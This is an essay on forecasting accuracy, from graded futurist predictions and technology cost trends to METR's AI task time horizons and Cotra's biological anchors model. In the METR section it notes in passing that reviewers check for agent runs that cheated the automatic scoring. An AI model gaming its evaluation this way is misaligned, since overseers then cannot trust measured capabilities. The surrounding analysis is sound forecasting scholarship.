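Luu objects that the 12% is a share of verdicts, not of predictions. Suppose ten people grade ten predictions, and each prediction gets one verdict of "true" and nine of "false". Then 10% of the verdicts are "true", but it would be wrong to say that 10% of the predictions came true. Luu scores each verdict from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false", averages the scores for each prediction, and finds that only three of the 105 averages round to "true".

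The objection is correct, but "3% accurate" would also be misleading, because an average can round to "true" only if the graders nearly all agree. By the same method, 32 predictions (30%) round to "false" and 70 fall in between. Luu considers the 2009 grading even less reliable than the 2019 grading, because it had fewer graders and most of them judged less than half of the list. Armstrong, the only volunteer who graded all 172 statements, supplied almost a third of the verdicts. Giving each volunteer equal weight changes the 2009 results by only about one percentage point, but the results still rest on only about three verdicts per statement.

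### Safe lists and bold lists

A hit rate doesn't show how good a forecaster is, even if every prediction is graded correctly. Suppose one forecaster makes 20 safe predictions, each of which informed people at the time would have given a 95% chance. The forecaster also gives each one 95%, and 19 come true. Another forecaster makes 20 bold predictions, each of which informed people would have given a 10% chance. This forecaster gives each one 40%, and eight come true, when informed people would have expected two.

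| | Safe list | Bold list |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 40% |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| Brier score of informed opinion | 0.0475 | 0.33 |
| Improvement on informed opinion | None | 27% |

The safe forecaster has a much higher hit rate and a better Brier score, although anyone could have written that list. We can see that the bold forecaster knew something only by comparing the forecasts with informed opinion. Boldness alone deserves no credit, because if the bold forecaster had said 90% every time, the Brier score would have been 0.49, much worse than that of informed opinion.

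The economist Bryan Caplan has something close to a real safe list. He reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets. As Luu explains, Caplan mostly waits for somebody to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. This strategy usefully makes people lose money on careless claims, but it will never predict a big change until that change is nearly certain. Bets have an advantage over lists because the odds record how hard the prediction seemed. Caplan was the 100 to 1 favorite in one of his wins, so it proves very little. Most of the others were at even odds, so at least one other person thought he was as likely to lose as to win.

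Luu applies the same idea to Kurzweil. Luu graded 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list that covers several of Kurzweil's books, and found four correct, or 7%. Luu says the correct ones tended to be dull, such as that no economic collapse would stop growth, or that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019. This weakens the defense some people make of such a record, that the predictions were daring. The correct predictions also didn't depend on Kurzweil's theory of accelerating progress, so they are no evidence for it.

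This is the right thing to check, and the result conflicts with the view that Kurzweil's record supports his model. But the two gradings covered different predictions, and neither sorted all of them by difficulty. To settle the matter, someone would have to sort the predictions by difficulty without knowing which had come true.

### Is the futurists' record fine?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection is that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky responded in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, citing a study he had asked Arb Research to do. Arb graded the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they had thought hard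 about future technology but weren't famous for having been right. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports Arb's verdict that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

Karnofsky concluded that long-range prediction isn't hopeless. He expects present-day forecasters of AI to do better than the novelists, because they collect evidence, state probabilities and practice calibration. He judges Kurzweil's record to be between "mediocre" and "fine", and his predictions to be too aggressive overall.

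Luu thinks Karnofsky is too generous to the forecasters at every step. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left the third group out of his hit rates. If 40 predictions are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses, leaving out the near misses gives a hit rate of 50%, while counting them as misses gives 40%. Luu also found vague statements among the successes. One said only that something "may well" happen, and another was a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Luu argues that stating probabilities helps only when the numbers come from a real understanding of the subject.

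Grading old predictions written in prose is difficult even for careful people. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network, run by an electronic brain, would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as right. After a reader objected that autopilots are not central control, Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was wrong.

Luu's own survey began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Of those with enough clear predictions to score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% right, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for predictions from 2004. Luu thinks Yegge did better because he knew his subject in depth, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that human lifespans were growing by "almost a half a year every year", and expected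 the annual gain to pass a full year within a decade. They were actually growing by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

The comparison with Yegge is weak evidence. Luu picked him from memory as someone with a good record, and acknowledges that this may bias the comparison. Yegge was also predicting developments in his own industry, mostly five to ten years ahead, so his advantage could come from the topic or the horizon as much as from his knowledge.

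The disagreement is partly about what a prediction is for. Luu's strict reading suits someone who has to act on the details, but it penalizes detailed predictions heavily because one wrong detail makes the whole statement false. A prediction with five independent details, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of being entirely right, so its author may have understood the future quite well and still be marked wrong. Karnofsky's looser reading gives credit for that understanding, but it also rewards vagueness. Neither reading compares the futurists with what other informed people expected at the time, which we would need to know to call their record good or bad.

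### A current scorecard

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids some of these problems. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them without changing their wording and gives a reason for every grade. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the authors count 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

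The treatment of partial hits affects the score most in the latest batch. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the score is 20% if partial hits count for nothing, 45% if they count as half and 70% if they count in full. One partial hit was a prediction that opposition to data centers would grow and would sway some of the 2026 US elections. The authors graded it before the election results were in.

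Some of the hits also depend on a generous reading. According to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, a prediction that investors would put over $100 million into "dedicated AI alignment organisations" came true when Anthropic raised $450 million. The prediction came true only if Anthropic, which sells AI models, counts as a dedicated alignment organization. The hits also vary a lot in difficulty. A 2020 prediction that attention-based neural networks, then mainly a tool for language, would take the lead in computer vision showed real insight. A later prediction, that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments, came close to predicting no change.

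Many of the missed predictions got the direction right but the date wrong. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. The authors accept that it is fair to count such predictions as misses. They also acknowledge that they could raise their score by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. But they don't give a probability for each prediction, so readers can't tell whether a hit rate of 48% is better or worse than they expected.

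### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser examined past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that they offer little evidence about how accurate such forecasts tend to be. He commissioned Fye and colleagues, who had done the earlier large study, to do a new one on long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from too. Of his seven reasons, three apply to nearly every list above: the forecasters rarely said how confident they were, there is usually no baseline, and few studies can show what made some forecasts better than others.

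A fourth reason is vague wording. In 1964 forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the prediction came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The fifth reason is that precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources the graders found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

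The sixth reason is that the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies later checked their forecasts. People who expect no one to check have less reason to think hard about a date, so their errors may be due more to the lack of checking than to the difficulty of predicting technology.

Finally, it is unclear how well old results apply to forecasters today. Unlike earlier forecasters, many of Muehlhauser's colleagues at Open Philanthropy had done hours of calibration training and knew the research on forecasting. That gives some reason to hope their forecasts will be better, but it doesn't show that they will be. The closest he found to good evidence was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasts, where accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, though by less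 than people often suggest. Muehlhauser thought the best approach would be to test different methods on many long-range questions under controlled conditions. But each experiment would take at least ten years.

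## Extrapolating trends, tested on past technologies and on AI task length

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by running it on old data and comparing its output with what followed. For example, a researcher could use transistor prices up to 1980 to forecast the 1990 price, then look up the real one. A hindcast can take an afternoon, while testing the method on new ten-year forecasts takes ten years. The test is fair only if the method follows fixed rules, because an expert who tries to forecast 1990 as if it were 1980 can't forget what happened in between.

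### Two laws of falling cost

Researchers have tested forecasting methods on past technology costs more thoroughly than on most subjects. Under Moore's law, in its general form, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year, while under Wright's law it falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. In 2013 Bela Nagy and colleagues tested these and several other laws on dozens of technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law "not far behind". Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), call the two roughly tied.

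We should expect Wright's law and Moore's law to perform almost equally well. Suppose the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every three years. The cost then falls by about 7% a year, and both laws give the same curve. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of total production changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, and that Wright's law was only slightly better. Moore's law is easier to apply to AI because it needs only dates and measurements.

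### How fast the error grows

Extrapolating a line gives a forecast without error bars. To add them, Farmer and Lafond modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and variance K². Shocks accumulate, so a technology keeps the gain from an unusually good year. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a straight line and treated deviations from it as temporary. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

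The size of the error follows in a few steps:

1. The forecaster doesn't know the true drift, so they use the average of the last m yearly changes.
2. To forecast τ years ahead, they start from today's value and add τ times that average.
3. Over those years, τ new shocks will occur. Each has a variance of K², and if they are independent, their sum has a variance of τK².
4. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because the past changes contained shocks too. The average of m independent shocks has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies this mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m.
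5. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

Variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Here is what the formula gives for a forecaster with six past yearly changes:

| Years ahead (τ) | From new shocks (τ) | From the estimated drift (τ²/6) | Total | Standard deviation, relative to one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.17 | 9.17 | 2.8 |
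| 10 | 10 | 16.67 | 26.67 | 4.8 |

The standard deviation is about 2.8 times as large at five years as at one year. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the ratio would be only 2.2. Once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back (τ > m), most of the uncertainty is about the trend.

The formula also shows that measuring more often does little to improve the estimate of the drift. The average of the yearly changes is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between cancel out and only a longer history gives a better estimate.

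### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond collected cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving, which ranged from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all, each using five past changes in cost. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks are not independent and a year of fast progress tends to follow another. After a correction for this correlation, a single error distribution fitted technologies with very different rates of progress.

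Forecasts based on more years of past data were also more accurate, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond examined most closely. This suggests that the underlying trends were fairly stable, because otherwise the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

The method gives probabilities as well as trend lines. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper every year, and Farmer and Lafond used 33 past changes to forecast the 2030 price from the 2013 price. The natural logarithm of the price should fall by 1.7 over those 17 years, an 82% drop in price. Their corrected formula gives the error in that logarithm a standard deviation of about 1.03. For the price not to fall at all, the forecast would have to be off by about 1.65 standard deviations, which has about a 5% chance.

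These results probably make the method look a little better than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the full period, including crude oil and nuclear power, but a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would last. Among the technologies they kept, forecasts made more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress, though there was much less data at that range.

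Experts don't obviously forecast better than trend models. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) compared past expert forecasts for six energy technologies with model forecasts generated as of earlier years, checking both against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the real cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it, but both experts and models mostly underestimated progress. This shows that a whole group of trends can speed up together. It isn't enough to conclude that trend models are always too cautious, because the six technologies benefited from the same wave of climate policy and so aren't independent tests.

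### Measuring how long a task AI can do

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing.

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that can be scored automatically. It pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. An AI agent then tries each task about six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring.

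Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the agent's ability and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β. For an invented agent with α = 3 and β = 0.6, this gives log₂ t = 5, or 32 minutes. The same agent would have an 80% horizon of only about six and a half minutes.

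A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long a person would need, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on the time a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, would need, which is longer than someone who already knew the code would take.

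Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up in 2024. They wrote that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings, or a little over four years at seven months each.

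### Revisions and newer measurements

METR has since changed both the tasks and the analysis. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
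| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure barely moved, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for later models such as GPT-5. So the choice of tasks can change the measured pace by about a fifth even when the models stay the same. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

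By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

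### Scoring the 2025 extrapolation

The March 2025 trend gives a forecast for every later model. The forecasts in the table start from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and double every seven months. METR's 95% intervals are in brackets where available.

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast | Measured | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) | 2.2 |
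| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 3.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 4 hours | At least 16 hours | At least 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | At most 21 | At most 8 hours | About 40 hours | At least 5 |

The extrapolation was too low every time, and by a growing factor. The first two forecasts fall below the lower end of METR's interval. The last row is the least exact, because the newest tasks differ from the old ones and "about a working week" is a rough figure.

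The trend forecast was still much better than a forecast of no change. Going from one hour to 40 takes 5.3 doublings, and the trend predicted three of them. A four-month doubling time would have given 38 hours after 21 months, close to the actual 40, but choosing that figure now relies on hindsight. Forecasters at the time had to weigh conflicting signs. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

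In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a probability distribution for the longest horizon at the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March she already thought this was much too conservative. A 40-hour result is at the edge of her top fifth, so her range was reasonable. She was right to raise her median above the trend, but she didn't raise it enough.

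Whether the 2025 trend failed or the miss was bad luck depends on how noisy such trends normally are. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks. A seven-month doubling time is faster than anything in their data, but extending their relationship that far gives a K of about 0.92. With six past changes, the standard deviation after 21 months would be a factor of four in either direction, so a miss by a factor of five would be unremarkable. However, the 95% range would have run from half an hour to 128 hours, which is too wide to be much use.

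The AI trend had looked much smoother than that. If its noise were more like that of hard drives, where K was 0.32, the standard deviation would be a factor of 1.6 and the miss would be more than three standard deviations, which noise alone would very rarely produce. Given how smooth the early data were, and that all four misses were on the same side, a real change of pace is more likely than noise.

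### A short series and a change of pace

The trend published in 2025 covered about six years, so the worked example above applies to it. If the typical error is a factor of two after one year, it is a factor of about seven after five years. At seven months per doubling, an error of that size moves the forecast date for month-long tasks about 20 months earlier or later. The momentum in Farmer and Lafond's data would widen this range.

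The random walk's drift depends on the first and last points, so having 33 models in the original set helps less than it might seem. METR never re-measured GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. If the 2019 starting point were wrong by a factor of two, a five-year forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 1.8.

The faster growth since 2024 makes it hard to decide how much history to use. Long histories improved forecasts for Farmer and Lafond's technologies, but a forecaster of the AI trend would have done better by ignoring most of the history. By the formula, though, a two-year forecast based on one past yearly change has error bars 50% wider than one based on six. A careful forecaster in 2025 could have mixed the long-run and post-2024 trends, which would have made the distribution wider, with a longer tail toward fast progress.

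Growth may not keep speeding up. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve in which progress accelerates towards infinity. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is also no shorter than the 89 days METR estimated in January for the period since 2024, though the two estimates come from different tasks. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to month-long tasks would take about two doublings, which is about seven months at the recent pace or 14 at the original one.

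### Too few long tasks

A shortage of long tasks makes the starting point of a forecast uncertain. Cotra points out that METR's set has many fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones, and that the best models can already do nearly all of the set, so the intervals for recent models are very wide. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly a factor of 1.9. A forecast extrapolated from that model alone has this error before any new shocks, and the error matters most for short-range forecasts.

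Only adding tasks would narrow the range much, because extra attempts at the same tasks add little. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 26 AIs and found that an AI's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time. The standard analysis would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent.

The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the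 line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move a forecast date by about eight months at the original pace and four at the recent one. The slope could be biased, however, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

Nguyen and Fithian also questioned whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve got better Brier and log scores than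 METR's on tasks not used for fitting. The relationship was close to METR's assumption for most of the range, so the overall trend still holds, but the relationship could be different for tasks longer than the 30 hours or so that the data covered. Another flat stretch would make the horizon rise quickly with little real improvement, a steep one would make it stall, and error bars based on past shocks don't allow for either.

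### Tasks neater than real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody can score automatically. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that automatic scoring also suits reinforcement learning, so these are the kind of tasks that AI developers find easiest to train for. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

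The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, but the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This adds a separate error, mostly in one direction, for anyone who uses METR's measure to forecast real work. It doesn't widen the error bars on a forecast of the measure itself. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this error with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from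 the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, so part of the gap may come from that conversion.

Naam finds that the gap between the chart and real work grew between June and October 2026, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the extrapolation. If the gap were constant at 33 times, real work would be about five doublings behind the chart, or 18 months at the recent pace, and forecasters could allow for that delay. If the gap keeps growing, real work has a different slope from the chart, and forecasting it requires a separate series. That series is only a few months long, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula, almost all the uncertainty in a forecast several years ahead would come from not knowing the trend.

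## A timeline split into measurable quantities in the biological anchors report

METR's chart can give a date for month-long tasks, but nobody knows which point on it would count as human-level AI. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked instead when a developer could afford enough computation to train a "transformative" model. According to *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to the report, a model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This defines the milestone by its effects, so it isn't quite the same as human-level AI.

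Cotra split the question into four quantities:

- the computation needed to train the model with the algorithms of 2020, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations)
- the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement
- the number of FLOP a dollar buys
- the most a developer will spend on one training run

Multiplying the last two quantities gives the computation a developer can afford in a given year. Multiplying that by the gain from better algorithms gives "effective" computation. The probability for each year is the chance that the 2020 requirement is lower than that year's effective computation.

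### Six guesses at the requirement

The requirement is by far the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce a brain. She counted this in several ways, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does between birth and the age of 32. The evolution anchor counts all the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the brain of a nematode worm. Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain and has the number of parameters (adjustable values) that a current network of that size would have. The training computation is then

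F × H × D

F is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. D is the number of such experiences training requires, which grows with the number of parameters. Cotra's central values are 10¹⁶ for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for the parameters. With a horizon of 32 seconds and roughly one experience per parameter, the total is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP, which matches the median of the short-horizon anchor. The medium and long horizons each raise the requirement by a further factor of about 300. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty because she found anything from one second to several years plausible.

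The genome anchor keeps the brain-like speed and long horizon but assumes the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

### A worked probability for 2050

Cotra's best-guess inputs begin with a $1 billion training run in 2025, when a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The calculation for 2050 goes as follows:

1. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 2¹⁰ times as much, or 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
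2. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. That ceiling is about $510 billion in 2050, and spending reaches it in the early 2040s.
3. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Halving every three years reduces it by a factor of about 320.
4. The effective computation is 5.1 × 10¹¹ × 4.1 × 10²⁰ × 320, or about 6.7 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

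Cotra gave each anchor a wide distribution with its own shape. The table simplifies these to bell curves on a logarithmic scale, each with a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP | Chance that 6.7 × 10³⁴ is enough | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 99% | 4.9% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³² | 83% | 16.5% |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 73% | 7.3% |
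| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 55% | 16.4% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁷ | 23% | 3.5% |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2% | 0.2% |
| More than any anchor | 10% | – | 0% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 49%, close to the 47% that Epoch AI gives for the full model. The same shortcut gives 7% for 2030, compared with 8% in the full model.

The full model gave a 50% probability of transformative AI by 2052, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability by 2036 was 2% under her conservative settings, 18% under her best-guess settings and 45% under her aggressive settings.

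In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 to 35%. Her main reason was that she no longer thought the milestone required a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since faster AI research would soon produce the other abilities. This made a smaller model and a shorter horizon more plausible. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, because newer chips were better, large companies got discounts and developers used their chips more efficiently.

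### Grading the inputs

Two audits compare the inputs with later data, mostly from Epoch AI. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) examines a successor model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) applies much of Crox's work to Cotra's report.

| Input | Cotra's 2020 forecast | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
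| Growth in spending per run | 1.4 times a year from 2025 | About 2.5 times a year |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3 times a year | 1.35 to 1.6 times a year |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 times a year | About 3 times a year |
| Size of the largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Roughly 5 to 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The last figure extrapolates from GPT-4, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by assuming two more years of growth at four to five times a year. Cotra's forecast of the size was good partly because two errors offset each other. She expected developers to spend more than they seem to have spent, but expected each dollar to buy less compute.

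The second row is harder to grade than it looks because Cotra expected spending to surge until 2025 and then slow down, while the measured growth comes mostly from before 2025. Alexander gives her credit for more or less predicting the boom in data centers, which seems fair. Her slower rate for later years could still prove right if companies run short of money.

The report's clear failure was its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no model can yet do. But even without that adjustment, the gain would be only 1.7 times a year. Alexander's explanation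 is that progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the best improvements, than at the frontier.

The measurement is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers usually define software progress as a reduction in the training computation needed to reach the same level of capability. The measured rate therefore depends on which capability they choose, and it includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

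Nobody can grade the requirement yet. Alexander argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do tasks that take people seconds but isn't transformative. But he confuses the length of task a finished model can do, which METR measures, with the amount of experience each lesson takes during training, which is Cotra's horizon. Cotra explicitly allows, under the short-horizon anchor, that a model might learn to plan over long periods without practicing on many long tasks. If models trained mostly on short lessons can now finish tasks that take people hours, that is evidence for the anchor.

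### Which errors moved the answer

Correcting one input at a time shows how much each one mattered. These medians come from the simplified version of the model above:

| Input corrected | Median year |
|---|---|
| None | 2051 |
| Spending (starting level and growth) | 2051 |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 2044 to 2050 |
| Starting FLOP per dollar (Cotra's own correction) | 2046 |
| Algorithmic progress | 2036 |
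| All of them | 2032 or 2033 |

Faster spending raises the chances for earlier years but doesn't change the median, because spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP well before 2050 at either growth rate. Algorithmic progress moves the median by 15 years because the simplified version doesn't limit it, while the original model had limits that varied by anchor. Reaching 50% in 2036 would take an algorithmic gain of more than 100,000-fold over 11 years, so that row assumes progress can continue for that long.

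In Davidson's model, AI could do all economically valuable tasks by about 2040. Crox's published audit found that updating only the growth rates moved this to late 2034, while reducing only the computation requirement moved it to 2032. Making both changes gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for a slowdown in growth and averaged several scenarios to reach 2030. Alexander cites this 2030 result as what Epoch AI's growth figures imply, but those figures account for only about half of the change. The rest came from Crox's judgement that the best AI of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied a computation requirement about 5,000 times lower than Davidson's. Crox admits that this estimate is hard to ground in data.

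Good forecasters could also do worse with the same decomposition. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put superforecasters' answers from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model, and the median moved to about 2090. The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, though their question covered only image recognition. But they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, which delayed the date more than any other input. They also forecast that the most expensive run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, a figure Epoch AI's estimates had already passed in 2023.

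A wider range for the growth rates would have improved the forecast. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* reran the model with other inputs and put the most likely period at 2025 to 2040. Hobbhahn also objected that using single fixed rates for prices and algorithms made Cotra's forecast overconfident. In the simplified model, the probability for 2036 is 16% with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and 49% with the measured rate. A forecaster in 2020 who gave the faster rate even a one-in-four chance would have put the probability at 24%.

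### Whether the anchors constrain the date at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought better inputs couldn't fix the method. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reviews his essay, whose subtitle calls biology-inspired timelines "The Trick That Never Works". Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much an AI will need, because the AI will work differently. How much it needs depends on what its designers know, and new knowledge can make an impossible project feasible, as it did for airplanes between 1900 and 1920. A steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent such a change. He expected that even two years before AI arrived, somebody would publish a biological estimate putting it 30 years away.

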